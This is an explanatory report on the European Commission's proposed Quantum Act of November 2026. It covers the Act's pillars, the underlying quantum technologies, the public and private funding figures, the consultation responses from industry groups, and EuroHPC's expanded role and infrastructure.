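# The European Commission's Quantum Act of November 2026

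## What the Quantum Act is, and the background it needs

The Quantum Act is a regulation that the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed on 25 November 2026. The Commission wants it to turn Europe's quantum research into an industry, secure the supplies that industry needs, and move public computer systems to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text, and both can change it.

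The European Commission, in *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, divides the proposed Act into three pillars: research excellence, bringing quantum technology into use, and keeping systems and supplies secure. For research, the Commission wants a network through which institutes across Europe would share facilities and expertise. To bring the technology into use, the Act would provide access to shared machines and, as Xinhua reported in *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026), help small companies develop products and reach public customers. The security pillar covers monitoring the supply chains for quantum hardware and replacing vulnerable encryption. The Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would carry out this work by joining EU and national programmes around shared priorities.

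The Act itself provides no funding. Its 94-page text sets aside nothing for research or for companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* Much of the early coverage nonetheless attached a sum of money to the Act. The €50 billion in the headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) is the target size of a separate planned fund, the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), for which the Act would provide the legal basis. The headline could suggest that quantum companies were about to receive the full amount, but they would share the fund with chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology, as GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) noted the next day.

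### Three technologies, at different stages

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter and light at the smallest scales to do things that conventional devices do badly or cannot do at all. *Quantum act* (2026), a European Parliament research briefing for its members, divides the field by task: quantum computing processes information, quantum communication transmits it, and quantum sensing measures physical quantities.

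An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, each of which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A group of qubits can be in a combination of all their joint settings, so a full description of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 qubits. A measurement returns only one setting, so those numbers can't be read out directly. The calculation has to be arranged so that the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other, and mathematicians know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem.

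Chemistry is the most natural use for a quantum computer. The electrons in a molecule obey the same quantum rules, so an exact description of them grows just as fast, and drug companies have to approximate how tightly a candidate molecule will bind to a protein. A large, reliable quantum computer could do this calculation more directly.

Such a machine is still some way off. Heat, vibration and stray fields disturb qubits, and errors build up before a long calculation can finish. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025) said that small processors exist and that the task is to build larger ones with a clear "quantum advantage", which means beating the best conventional supercomputers at a specific task on speed, accuracy or energy use. The strategy's inventory of suppliers adds up to 39 machines from companies based in the EU and 39 from American ones, across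 five ways of building the hardware. That variety suggests that engineers have not settled on a design, but the tally is a poor guide to who is ahead because it counts small and large machines equally. Sixteen months later, errors remain a central problem. The Commission now proposes "Grand Challenges", which are funding competitions for specific technical hurdles, and one of them is on making quantum computers work reliably when errors occur, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026).

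Quantum communication sends information in the states of single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures such a particle will generally disturb it, which makes the method useful for sharing secret keys. Two government offices can exchange a key over optical fibre and compare a sample of it for signs of disturbance. If they find too many, they throw the key away. Otherwise, they use it to encrypt ordinary messages. The EU is already investing in EuroQCI, a network for secure quantum communication. Post-quantum cryptography, the encryption that the Act would bring into public systems, is a different technology that runs on ordinary computers and needs no quantum hardware.

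Quantum sensors make use of the same sensitivity that causes problems in quantum computers. A cloud of very cold atoms falling in a vacuum responds measurably to tiny differences in gravity. A ship carrying an instrument that uses this effect could compare its readings with a gravity map to work out its position, even if someone were jamming the satellite signals. Another of the Grand Challenges would fund work on navigation devices that need no satellites, so this too is a goal and not yet a commercial product.

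The Science Media Center Germany, which gathers expert comment for journalists, describes quantum computing and communication as subjects of research whose applications are so far mostly hypothetical. It says quantum sensors have found their first uses, though most of them are immature (introduction to the statements by Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues in *Tech-Souveränität*, 2026). The European Commission's 2025 strategy is more optimistic. It lists MRI scanners alongside quantum computers that solve problems in logistics and finance, and calls them all breakthroughs that are "beginning to reshape key industries". That understates the role of MRI, which hospitals have used for decades, and goes well beyond what the facts support for quantum computing, including facts the strategy gives a few pages later.

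### From a prototype to something a customer can order

A laboratory prototype only has to work once, or on most days, with its builders present. A customer also needs an independently confirmed performance figure, a delivery date, spare parts, software updates, and someone to call when the machine stops.

GeekRadar illustrates the gap with a small company that has built a very sensitive instrument. The company can measure a signal on its own bench, but it may have to repeat the measurement at a facility that a prospective buyer trusts before anyone will finance a production run. The buyer also wants to know what happens if a component fails years after delivery, and a company that has never run a production line has trouble answering. Each side waits for the other, and funding alone may not solve this. This is why the Commission's plans for bringing quantum technology into use emphasise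 test facilities and first public customers.

Europe already has one public customer of this kind, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Through this EU body, the Union and participating countries pool money to buy and run supercomputers for researchers and companies to use. It has also begun to install quantum computers in several member states. The European Commission calls these machines prototypes, and says that buying them this early creates a market for European suppliers and lets more users find out what the technology is good for. EuroHPC connects the quantum computers to conventional supercomputers, where they are supposed to work as accelerators, taking over the parts of a calculation that suit them. The Act would expand its role. Stanciuc reports that EuroHPC would run the Quantum Europe Framework Initiative, which covers much more than computers.

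### Grants and equity

A public body can support a young company by buying a machine from it, giving it a research grant or making an equity investment in it. Much of the confusion around the €50 billion comes from treating grants and equity investments as the same thing.

A public grant pays for a specified piece of work. If a company receives €2 million to halve the error rate of its qubits, it has to do the research and account for the money, but it normally repays nothing, even if the research fails, and its owners keep all their shares.

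An equity investor buys part of a company. Suppose a fund and a company's owners agree that the company is worth €80 million, and the fund then puts €20 million into it. The company is now worth €100 million, including the new cash, and the fund owns a fifth of it. If another firm later buys the whole company for €500 million, and no one has invested more in the meantime, the fund receives €100 million. If the company goes bankrupt, the fund will probably lose its whole investment. The company can spend the money on whatever the business needs, including factories and sales staff. The investor gains a say in how the company is run and, with a large enough stake, in whether it can be sold to a foreign buyer.

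Equity therefore suits a company that has something to sell and wants to grow. It is a poor way to fund basic physics, which produces knowledge that investors can't own shares in. A university group with an idea for a better qubit will still need grants. STEF would make equity and similar investments, so it would not meet that need even at its full target size.

### How the Act differs from the AI Act

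The Quantum Act relies on grants, shares and public orders, which are tools of industrial policy. This sets it apart from the better-known AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which restricts uses of a technology that was already on the market. The AI Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places duties on those who supply or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

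The Quantum Act is mainly meant to build an industry. According to the introduction to Kettemann and colleagues, the draft largely lacks rules on standards, safety or prohibited practices. It also contains little about what customers may compute on quantum machines. The obligations it does contain are enforceable, but they mostly concern trade and public administration: who may sell quantum technology to public bodies, where certain critical components may come from, and when administrations must start asking for post-quantum cryptography in what they buy.

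The two laws' treaty bases reflect this difference. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market. Five days before the Quantum Act appeared, the European Parliament briefing reported that the Commission was preparing it under the treaty articles on industrial policy and research.

Whether this is the right order depends on how early one thinks rules should come. Sensible limits are hard to write for applications that nobody has built, and limits written too soon could burden the small companies that the Act is supposed to help. Matthias Kettemann, a professor of law at Innsbruck, argues that the field's immaturity is a reason to build in ethical principles now, because lawmakers were late to address the consequences of social media and AI. Before the proposal came out, Kop and Forrest, two specialists in technology governance, had asked for a single law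 combining industrial policy with product regulation. The industrial policy would follow the model of the EU's Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production. The product regulation would resemble the EU's rules for machinery or toys, under which makers show that their goods meet essential requirements, usually by following technical standards. The Commission's proposal includes much of the industrial policy they wanted but little of the regulation.

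### How a proposal becomes law, and where the money comes from

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state once it takes effect, whereas a directive, the other main type of EU law, sets goals that each country writes into its own legislation. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose either. It sends its proposal to Parliament and the Council. Parliament, which citizens elect, works through the text in committee and votes on amendments. In the Council, ministers from the 27 governments agree on their own version, usually by qualified majority, which means at least 15 countries with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population between them. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then work out a compromise with the Commission present, and the proposal becomes law only if both bodies adopt the same final text. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal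 to adoption.

Funding is decided separately. The long-term EU budget, officially the multiannual financial framework, caps EU spending in each broad area over seven years. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027. According to the European Parliament briefing, most EU funding for quantum technology under it comes from Horizon Europe, the main research programme, partly through EuroHPC, and from Digital Europe, a programme for putting digital technology to use. The next long-term budget starts in 2028 and is still being negotiated. Xinhua reported the Commission as saying that future quantum funding will depend on that budget and on the rules of the programmes under it. The same goes for STEF, which Kitson (2026) describes in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* as a plan at an early stage.

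The voting rules for the budget are also stricter. All 27 governments must agree to the ceilings, and Parliament must consent to the result but cannot amend it. A government that could be outvoted on the Quantum Act can therefore hold up the budget that would fund the Act's programmes. Parliament and the Council could also adopt the Act in full but leave those programmes short of money.

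## How the Act was prepared, 2023 to November 2026

Almost three years passed between the EU governments' first joint statement on quantum technology and the Commission's proposal. The diagnosis hardly changed in that time: Europe does excellent research and spends a good deal of public money on it, but its companies stay small. The law's provisions took longer to settle, and some of the most consequential were added late.

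### From a declaration to a strategy

In December 2023, member states signed a European declaration on quantum technologies. Their "ultimate aim" was to make the Union the "quantum valley of the world", and they promised to cooperate with the Commission towards it. The declaration was a political statement and committed nobody to a sum of money. Sources differ slightly on who signed and when. The European Parliament briefing lists all 27 governments as signatories in December 2023. Europalov's *EUs kvanteteknologiforordning*, an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, gives 26 and dates the declaration to 2024. Some governments probably joined after the first signing, which could explain the difference.

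In January 2025, the Commission announced a quantum strategy and a quantum act in the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for making the EU economy more productive. It presented both as ways to close the innovation gap with competitors. The Commission had therefore committed itself to legislation half a year before it published its analysis of the problem. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other civil society groups, responded to the strategy in an opinion titled *Quantum strategy*. The opinion supported the overall approach but asked for a careful assessment of whether new regulation was necessary.

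The Commission published the Quantum Europe Strategy on 2 July 2025. The strategy has five priorities: research and innovation, shared infrastructure, quantum companies and their supply chains, uses in space and defence, and skills. It has no legal force, so the Commission had to leave some matters for the Act. The most important were the rules for governing a planned initiative that would align EU and national research around a common agenda. In the meantime, the Commission planned to extend the remit of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking from quantum computers to all quantum technologies, starting with an amendment in the third quarter of 2025.

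### Public money, private money and what the figures cover

The case for the Act relies on a few numbers that politicians and journalists tend to quote together. The numbers measure different things over different periods, and some are inconsistent with each other.

The EU has about a third of the world's quantum companies, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. This estimate counts firms regardless of their size. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's paper *Quantum Act* (2025) puts the share at 32 per cent, citing the Centre's research, and adds that the European companies are generally younger and smaller than others. It also cites the same research as finding that the EU holds 6 per cent of the world's quantum patents, against 23 per cent for the United States and 46 per cent for China. In the Strategy, the Commission reported only that Europe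 ranks third, which is true but does not show how far behind it is. Patents are an imperfect measure too, since companies in some countries file them more readily than in others.

European governments have announced €8.6 billion in public funding for quantum technology and the US has announced €5.3 billion, according to totals Stanciuc takes from the text of the proposal. Announced money can take a long time to reach anyone. The French programme PROQCIMA, for example, offers up to €500 million to five hardware companies over ten years. A total of announcements would include the full €500 million from the start, but the state reviews the companies' progress every two years and keeps only the best performers, so a company that drops out early will receive little of the money.

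The Strategy gives a larger figure for Europe. It puts investment over the five years to mid-2025 at more than €11 billion, with nearly €2 billion from the EU and more than €9 billion from national governments. The €8.6 billion most likely covers national governments alone, since it is close to their share of the Strategy's total. Adding the EU's €2 billion brings it to about €10.6 billion, and the remaining gap is small enough to come from different cut-off dates, exchange rates or lists of programmes. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, and the larger total is itself in some doubt. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes the national €9 billion as pledged, where the Commission wrote "invested", and spreads the EU's €2 billion over the years since 2012.

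Europe falls behind in private funding. Stanciuc reports that EU start-ups raised about €1.1 billion in 2025, while their American rivals raised about €7 billion. At the launch in November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said that Europe attracts 5 per cent of the world's private quantum funding and the US 50 per cent. She had given the same shares when she presented the Strategy in July 2025, according to Science|Business' *EU unveils plan to boost quantum research and innovation*.

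The shares therefore cannot describe the whole of 2025, and they don't match the sums for that year. If €1.1 billion were 5 per cent of the world total, the total would be €22 billion. If €7 billion were half of it, the total would be €14 billion. The US leads by ten to one in the shares and by a little over six to one in the sums. The ratio depends heavily on what is counted, so the lower figure doesn't show that Europe is catching up. The Joint Research Centre looked only at venture capital, meaning investment in young, risky companies, and found €2.9 billion for American quantum firms and €862 million for EU ones between 2012 and 2024, which is closer to three to one.

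Recent investments are large for such a small industry. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate that private investment in American quantum start-ups tripled between 2023 and 2024 while it fell by 40 per cent in Europe. In 2025, PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in one funding round, nearly as much as all EU quantum start-ups together raised that year.

All of these comparisons probably understate the American lead, because they leave out what large technology companies spend on their own quantum laboratories. IBM and Google do not need to raise money as start-ups do. Europe has few such companies in quantum computing, which DIGITALEUROPE calls a vulnerability because it leaves smaller firms more dependent on public funding and public orders.

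The figures are good evidence that Europe is short of private money, not public money, but weaker evidence of the cause. According to the Commission, Europe has too little capital for companies past their first years and spreads its public support over too many programmes. But the Strategy also mentions a lack of early customers among big industrial firms. Investors may be staying away for that reason, in which case more capital would help only up to a point.

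### The call for evidence

On 29 October 2025, the Commission asked for views on the planned law. Its four-page *Call for evidence for an impact assessment* sets out problems under three "pillars".

Under research, the Commission complained that national programmes duplicated each other and that results took too long to reach industry. Under industrial capacity, it listed a shortage of pilot lines, which are small production lines where companies can test a manufacturing process before building a factory. It also listed slow permits for clean rooms, weak demand and heavy reliance on suppliers outside the EU for lasers, control electronics and the refrigeration that many quantum computers need. Under supply chains, it said that nobody was systematically tracking which parts might run short or which European suppliers a foreign buyer might acquire. The Commission was especially worried that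 quantum start-ups depended on investors from outside the EU for their largest funding rounds, since these investors could eventually take control or move the company abroad.

Each pillar came with a set of options. The proposal took the most ambitious one in all three.

| Pillar | Leaving things as they were | Alternatives in the call for evidence | What the Commission proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
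| Research and innovation | National programmes and separate EU funding calls | A single EU framework under EuroHPC, with binding objectives and joint EU and national funding for selected research projects | The Quantum Europe Framework Initiative, which EuroHPC would run |
| Industrial capacity | Investment left to private companies and markets | Intermediate: national and occasional EU funding for a limited number of pilot lines and design platforms. Most ambitious: dedicated EU tools, including strategic projects, faster permits and possibly "buy European" clauses | Dedicated EU tools, including strategic projects and limits on who may sell to public bodies |
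| Supply chains | Poor knowledge of dependencies; inconsistent rules on foreign investment and exports | EU-level monitoring with joint risk assessments, stockpiles and more varied sources of supply | EU-level monitoring, and a power to restrict who may supply critical components |

In a footnote to the call, the Commission described the options as indicative and denied any preference among them, but the rest of the document makes that hard to believe. It described the status quo for supply chains as "weak visibility of dependencies", which few respondents would choose, and for two of the pillars it offered only one alternative to doing nothing. On research, the Commission had also announced months earlier that EuroHPC would take on all quantum technologies. No option included a new body devoted to quantum technology or the rules on its use that some academics wanted.

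One part of the research option may have become weaker between the call and the launch. The call included "binding objectives" for the single framework, but at the launch the European Commission spoke of "shared priorities". The difference matters because national governments pay for most of Europe's quantum research, and a government can agree with a priority while continuing to fund its own projects.

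The Commission also planned a four-week consultation of selected experts instead of a general public consultation, in which anyone can answer a questionnaire. It reasoned that the subject was highly technical, the products were mostly not yet on the market, and the law would directly affect only a limited number of specialists. Companies and other organisations could still respond to the call itself until 26 November, a deadline the Commission later extended to 15 December (*Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act*, 2025).

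### What the respondents wanted

DIGITALEUROPE sent its answer on 15 December, at the end of the extra time. The association represents more than 45,000 businesses that operate in Europe, including global corporations. Its main request was that the EU not regulate quantum technology yet. It argued that many products were at an early stage and that rules written now could lock in current business models. Until commercial uses settled, it said, existing laws that apply to all technologies should be enough. It cited the AI Act as a warning, because the EU was already planning to delay parts of that law. However, it wanted concrete targets and deadlines for post-quantum cryptography. This is consistent with its main request, since the US standards body NIST has already developed standards for that technology.

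DIGITALEUROPE wanted a single coordinating body. It accepted EuroHPC as a temporary solution but thought the Act should eventually create a separate joint undertaking for quantum technology, and a board of officials, companies and researchers to set priorities and choose cross-border projects. The German digital association Bitkom made a similar request in *EU Quantum Act*. The Commission stayed with EuroHPC. This saves time because EuroHPC already has staff, rules and experience of buying quantum computers, but it has less experience with sensors and communication networks, whose customers have little to do with supercomputing centres.

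DIGITALEUROPE also preferred grants to loans, particularly for the expensive stage between a working demonstration and a product. A loan from the European Investment Bank is of limited use to a hardware company that expects years of development before it has much revenue, and the bank's conditions can hinder other investors. The association recommended the French approach, in which companies keep receiving grants as long as they reach agreed milestones. It also wanted public investors to decide faster, within three months, to match the speed of private investors.

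DIGITALEUROPE's most specific industrial proposal was a shared factory for quantum chips. Start-ups cannot afford their own clean rooms and specialised tools, so the association wanted the EU to strengthen the existing pilot lines and then gather the most important equipment in a permanent "foundry", a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs. The EU, national governments and private investors would fund it jointly. Such a plant needs enough orders to stay busy, and the association notes that low production volumes make it hard to attract private investment in quantum chip facilities.

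The Federation of German Industries (BDI) answered on 26 November. Its *Recommendations on the EU Quantum Act* (2025) focus on what BDI calls a clear gap between research and industrial application. BDI wanted regional clusters where scientists, start-ups and established manufacturers would work together, and test sites with a commercial purpose, such as sites for portable sensors. It also wanted government to act as an "anchor customer", a first large buyer whose orders help a company plan ahead. This would require ministries to identify their needs early, in areas such as transport and security, and tell the companies that could meet them.

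BDI asked the EU to remain open to different technical designs, since nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will win, but also to direct money to the areas most likely to succeed. To address the tension between these aims, the federation proposed comparing technologies with common benchmarks and tracking results, such as the number of industrial pilot projects or how often research reaches a company. Unlike DIGITALEUROPE, it wanted at least one set of rules early, covering exports. Many quantum devices have both military and civilian uses, and companies need to know which of them they may export and under what conditions. BDI thought early EU guidance would keep legal uncertainty from slowing research.

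BDI's largest request, concerning private capital, was for two or three European funds of at least €10 billion each, big enough to invest more than €50 million in a company at a time. The funds would serve young companies in several advanced technologies, including quantum.

In August 2025, before the call opened, the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) published a response to the Strategy on behalf of more than 210 companies and organisations, according to QuIC (2025). The Quantum Insider's *Europe's Quantum Strategy Faces Calls for Urgent Action* summarises QuIC's demands as more investment, simpler governance and member states that follow one plan. QuIC warned that without these, Europe could end up as a customer for other countries' quantum technology.

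QuIC members with headquarters in the EU drafted the main sections of its *Position Paper on the Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025). Members from elsewhere contributed to the early discussions, and a separate chapter presents their views. The consortium said it divided the work this way to follow the Commission's guidance. It was thus already separating companies by nationality more than a year before the Commission proposed doing the same for suppliers to public bodies.

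The industry groups disagreed on how far the Act should favour European products. DIGITALEUROPE accepted that it might do so, but insisted that companies and laboratories must be able to work with partners in countries such as the US, the UK, Canada and Japan. European manufacturers rely on such partners for cooling equipment, lasers and special materials, and a ban on foreign technology could set them back. Bitkom wanted governments to use public procurement to shape the market.

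QuantERA, a network of public research funders, supported the Act but feared that a law about industry would neglect the underlying science. The network asked for explicit support for basic and applied research, and for "widening", the EU's term for bringing in countries with weaker research systems. It argued that industrial capacity depends on a steady supply of new results, so cutting research would eventually reduce that capacity too.

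### A moving date and the leaked drafts

The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the Act for the second quarter of that year, as the European Parliament recorded in its file on the law. When the call for evidence opened, Agence Europe's *European Commission opens initial call for evidence to shape its legislation* repeated that date, but the call itself gave the second half of 2026. The department drafting the law apparently did not expect to meet the official schedule, even before it had received any responses.

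By September 2026, the date had become less certain. Thomas Skordas, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, said that the Act could still arrive that year but that internal delays might push it into 2027 (Tar, 2026, *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up*). In early November, the Commissioners' agenda listed the Act for the 18th (The European Post, 2026, *Quantum Chip Makers Await The EU Quantum Act Due On 18 November*). On 20 November, the European Parliament briefing gave 24 November as the expected date. The Commissioners adopted the proposal on 25 November, nearly five months after the end of the quarter set in the work programme.

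In the weeks before the Commission unveiled the Act, leaked drafts indicated that it would favour European suppliers, according to Stanciuc's *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry* (2026). In a second article a few hours later, Stanciuc wrote that the full proposal confirmed this, with public money going mainly to European companies.

The larger changes came between the call for evidence and the proposal. In October 2025, the Commission wrote only that it could explore "buy European" clauses where EU law and international commitments allowed them, and that any coordinated purchasing would be limited to space and to products with both civilian and military uses. Thirteen months later, it proposed an enforceable rule that would exclude many foreign-controlled companies from public contracts for quantum technology. The rule would exempt companies from countries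 with suitable EU agreements, which gives DIGITALEUROPE some of what it wanted.

The call did not mention post-quantum cryptography. Its third pillar dealt with the supply of quantum hardware, and the replacement of vulnerable encryption was added later. The Commission had justified the narrow consultation by the small number of specialists involved, but a duty to ask for new encryption would also affect public administrations that have never bought a quantum device and may never do so.

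The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is also missing from the call, which mentions "public-private investment" only in general terms. The Commission's target of €50 billion is well above the €20 billion to €30 billion that BDI's two or three funds would have held at their minimum size.

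## What the proposal offers research, infrastructure and companies

The Act's support for research and industry would run mainly through the Quantum Europe Framework Initiative. In July 2025, the Commission planned a narrower "Quantum Europe Research and Innovation Initiative", which Science|Business reported was meant to cover basic research, pilot lines, design tools and industrial applications. The 2026 version is broader because the Commission now wants to use it to deliver all three pillars of the Act, including security.

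### How the Framework Initiative would work

Under the proposal, governments would align their national quantum strategies with common priorities, writes Souissi (2026) in *Quantum Act : 7 choses à savoir sur le projet européen pour les technologies quantiques*. Europe already has a joint agenda for computing, simulation, communication and sensing, but governments did not have to follow it when deciding what to fund. The agenda came out of work in 2024 to coordinate national strategies with the Quantum Flagship, an EU research programme that began in 2018, according to the European Parliament briefing.

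Suppose Denmark, Austria and Portugal each plan to spend €10 million on test equipment for quantum sensors. Today they might all buy much the same equipment. With a common plan, one country could build a vibration-free chamber, another a magnetically shielded room and the third a site for outdoor trials, and companies from all three countries could use all three facilities. The governments would have to tell each other their plans before committing the money, and each would have to trust the other two to let its companies in.

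The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking would run the Initiative. On its governing board, the Commission casts half the votes on behalf of the EU and the participating countries share the other half. If those rules stay as they are, neither side could push through a decision alone. In 2025, the Commission also promised outside advice from a board of leading quantum scientists and technology experts, including Nobel laureates. The chip-industry site Design & Reuse presented this as an improvement on the EU's Chips Act, which critics had faulted for lacking strategic oversight.

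Some of the duties on governments would be easier to enforce than others. Each member state would have to set up at least one centre to help companies, and it would be easy to check whether it had. The duty to align national programmes with priorities such as "reliable quantum computers" would be harder to enforce, because a ministry can describe almost any existing programme as serving such a priority, and the Commission would find it hard to prove otherwise in court. The introduction to the statements by Kettemann and colleagues says that the draft also sets development and cooperation goals for the member states, but a cooperation goal is hard to enforce against a single country.

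The EU treaties limit how far stricter duties could go. The EU may run research programmes, but these cannot stop a country from running its own. The Parliament briefing lists the treaty article on industrial policy among the Act's planned legal bases. That article lets the EU support what governments do but not harmonise their laws. The Initiative would therefore depend largely on persuading national governments.

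### EuroHPC's wider role

EuroHPC's quantum work had grown before the Act appeared, through a change mostly about artificial intelligence. In July 2025, the Commission proposed amending EuroHPC's founding regulation to let it set up AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models. In its explanation, available in the Council of the EU's document register, the Commission describes the amendment as "an opportunity" to add provisions on quantum technology.

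In its text of the amendment, the Council of the EU extends EuroHPC's work beyond quantum computing to communication, sensing and metrology, the science of measurement. One long-term aim is a European "fault-tolerant" quantum computer, which keeps calculating correctly even when individual parts fail. The Council also asks EuroHPC to continue funding early research, because breakthroughs depend on it. This partly addresses QuantERA's worry that industrial policy would crowd out basic science. The Council says EU contributions should rise too, but only "subject to budgetary availability".

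Parliament had little influence on this change. The treaties leave the rules of joint undertakings to the Council, so Parliament could only give a non-binding opinion, which it did on 17 December 2025 in *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The Council adopted the amendment early in 2026. The Quantum Act, however, needs the agreement of both institutions, which gives Parliament much more influence over what EuroHPC would do with its new powers.

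The amendment allowed EuroHPC to fund work across the whole quantum field. The Act would also make it responsible for coordinating national programmes. That takes different skills from buying machines, such as persuading a research ministry to drop a project it favours. EuroHPC would be doing this while setting up the gigafactories, which cost far more than anything in its quantum programme.

The Chips Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC's counterpart for semiconductors, would keep responsibility for quantum chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatták az uniós Quantum Act tervezetét* (2026). This makes sense for manufacturing, because quantum chips need many of the same clean rooms and tools as ordinary ones. But DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom had asked for a single quantum body, and a company that makes both a chip and the instrument around it would have to deal with two organisations.

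### A research network and grand challenges

The proposed network of research institutes is meant to let scientists use equipment that their own institute doesn't have. For example, a group in Lisbon might have designed a new type of superconducting qubit but lack the refrigerator to cool it to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, while a laboratory in Delft has one free for two weeks. Scientists who know each other often share equipment informally. A formal network would help those without such contacts, many of them in countries with weaker research systems, provided that someone pays for the travel, technicians and machine time.

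In the grand challenges, the funder would name the problem and teams would compete on how close they get to solving it, whereas in ordinary research calls teams often choose their own topic within a broad theme and reviewers judge the plan. The French PROQCIMA programme takes a similar approach to the grand challenges, dropping the weaker companies as it goes along. The 2025 Strategy announced two challenges for 2025 to 2027, one in quantum computing and one in navigation.

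The computing challenge concerns errors. The surface code, the most studied method of error correction, spreads the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over a grid of physical qubits. A grid of side d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, including the ones that check for errors. The method starts to reduce errors when the physical qubits fail less than about once in a hundred operations. If they fail once in a thousand, the logical error rate falls roughly tenfold each time d increases by two. A grid with d = 11 would then make about one error in ten million rounds of checking, but it needs 241 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Useful calculations in chemistry would probably take hundreds of logical qubits or more.

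A ship or aircraft navigating without satellite signals can estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration and adding up the movement, but small measurement errors add up as well. A constant error of one thousandth of a metre per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 180 metres after ten minutes. With a sensor a hundred times as stable, it would be off by less than two metres. Cold-atom sensors can reach that stability in a laboratory, but on a ship they have to keep working through vibration, tilting and temperature changes.

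Contests suit problems like these, where everyone agrees what counts as success. They work less well when the target favours one design. A prize for the most qubits, for example, would favour technologies that are easy to scale up over those with fewer but better qubits. The common benchmarks that BDI requested would help avoid this.

### The machines and how users would find them

Since 2023, EuroHPC has signed agreements with eight sites across the EU to host quantum computers. It pays up to half the price of each machine, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. The sites have deliberately chosen different technologies.

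| Site | Machine | What serves as a qubit |
|---|---|---|
| Poznań, Poland | PIAST-Q | Charged atoms held in place by electric fields |
| Ostrava, Czechia | VLQ | Superconducting circuits |
| Garching, Germany | Euro-Q-Exa | Superconducting circuits |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Lucy | Particles of light |
| Bologna, Italy | EuroQCS-Italy | Neutral atoms held by lasers |
| Barcelona, Spain | EuroQCS-Spain | Superconducting circuits |
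| Amsterdam, Netherlands | EuroSSQ-HPC | Electron spins in a semiconductor |
| Bissen, Luxembourg | MeluXina-Q | Electron spins in a semiconductor |

The computers open some time after their hosting agreements are signed. The first two to open were PIAST-Q, with 20 qubits, in June 2025 and VLQ, with 24 qubits, in September 2025. EuroHPC has also co-funded two devices from the French company Pasqal, in France and Germany, that each control more than 100 atoms.

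A laptop can simulate the 20 or so qubits in the first two machines. A full description of 24 qubits takes about 270 megabytes, and each further qubit doubles that. At 40 qubits it takes about 18 terabytes, which only a supercomputer can hold in memory, and at 50 it takes about 18,000 terabytes. So for now, researchers can get the same results more cheaply on ordinary computers than on the early machines.

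This also explains the design of the common service platform, where users would find European emulators, simulators and quantum computers. An emulator is software that imitates a quantum computer on an ordinary computer. "Simulator" sometimes means the same, but physicists also use the word for special-purpose quantum devices such as Pasqal's, which recreate one kind of physical system and cannot run every program. A researcher could debug a program on an emulator before applying for scarce time on real hardware.

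As GeekRadar points out, users who find a machine through the platform would still be subject to each facility's allocation rules. A chemist in Vienna might identify the right computer in Bologna within minutes, then wait months for a slot or learn that the site reserves most of its time for the countries that funded it. Host countries have each paid a large part of the cost, so they have a reason to put their own users first. The platform would therefore be much more useful with a single application form and common rules.

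### Test sites, communication networks and pilot lines

Stanciuc reports that EuroHPC would also build shared testing and communication infrastructure inside the EU. Shared testing would help because companies tend to publish their most favorable measurements. One manufacturer gives the number of qubits, another the error rate of its best qubit pair, and a third the time for a specially chosen calculation. A shared facility could run the same tests on all three. Unlike a company's test bench, it would also have its own credibility to protect.

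Quantum communication networks need public coordination because long links may depend on stations in other countries. Ordinary optical fibre absorbs light, so only about one photon in a hundred arrives after 100 kilometres, and one in ten billion after 500. Ordinary networks boost the signal along the way, but a booster would have to measure or copy the photons, which would destroy the quantum information. Over long distances, operators therefore have to use satellites or a chain of guarded stations, each of which decrypts the key and encrypts it again. A chain from Paris to Warsaw would need stations in Germany, and the French and Polish governments would have to trust the people running them.

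The EU is testing such connections through two pilots, EuroQCI on the ground and IRIS², its planned satellite network, according to June 2025 slides by the Commission official Oscar Diez (Diez 2025). The 2025 Strategy also included plans for a pilot facility for a "quantum internet", a network that would pass on quantum information without decrypting it at each stop. Such a network requires quantum repeaters, which so far exist only as experiments.

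In 2025, the Commission planned a shared design facility and six pilot lines where companies could try out manufacturing processes for quantum chips, with up to €50 million in public funding, according to Design & Reuse. Having several lines makes technical sense because a process for superconducting circuits is of little use to a company that works with light.

The pilot lines are also expensive, because each needs specialists and maintenance even when it has few orders. However, they could show whether there is enough demand for DIGITALEUROPE's permanent foundry before anyone builds it.

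### Hubs, acceleration centres and strategic projects

The proposal includes two kinds of support centre. A small number of innovation hubs would offer companies engineering help, equipment and training, according to Stanciuc. Every member state would also have at least one acceleration centre. HardverFokusz.hu calls these competence and acceleration centres, which suggests that they would advise new users as well as help young companies grow.

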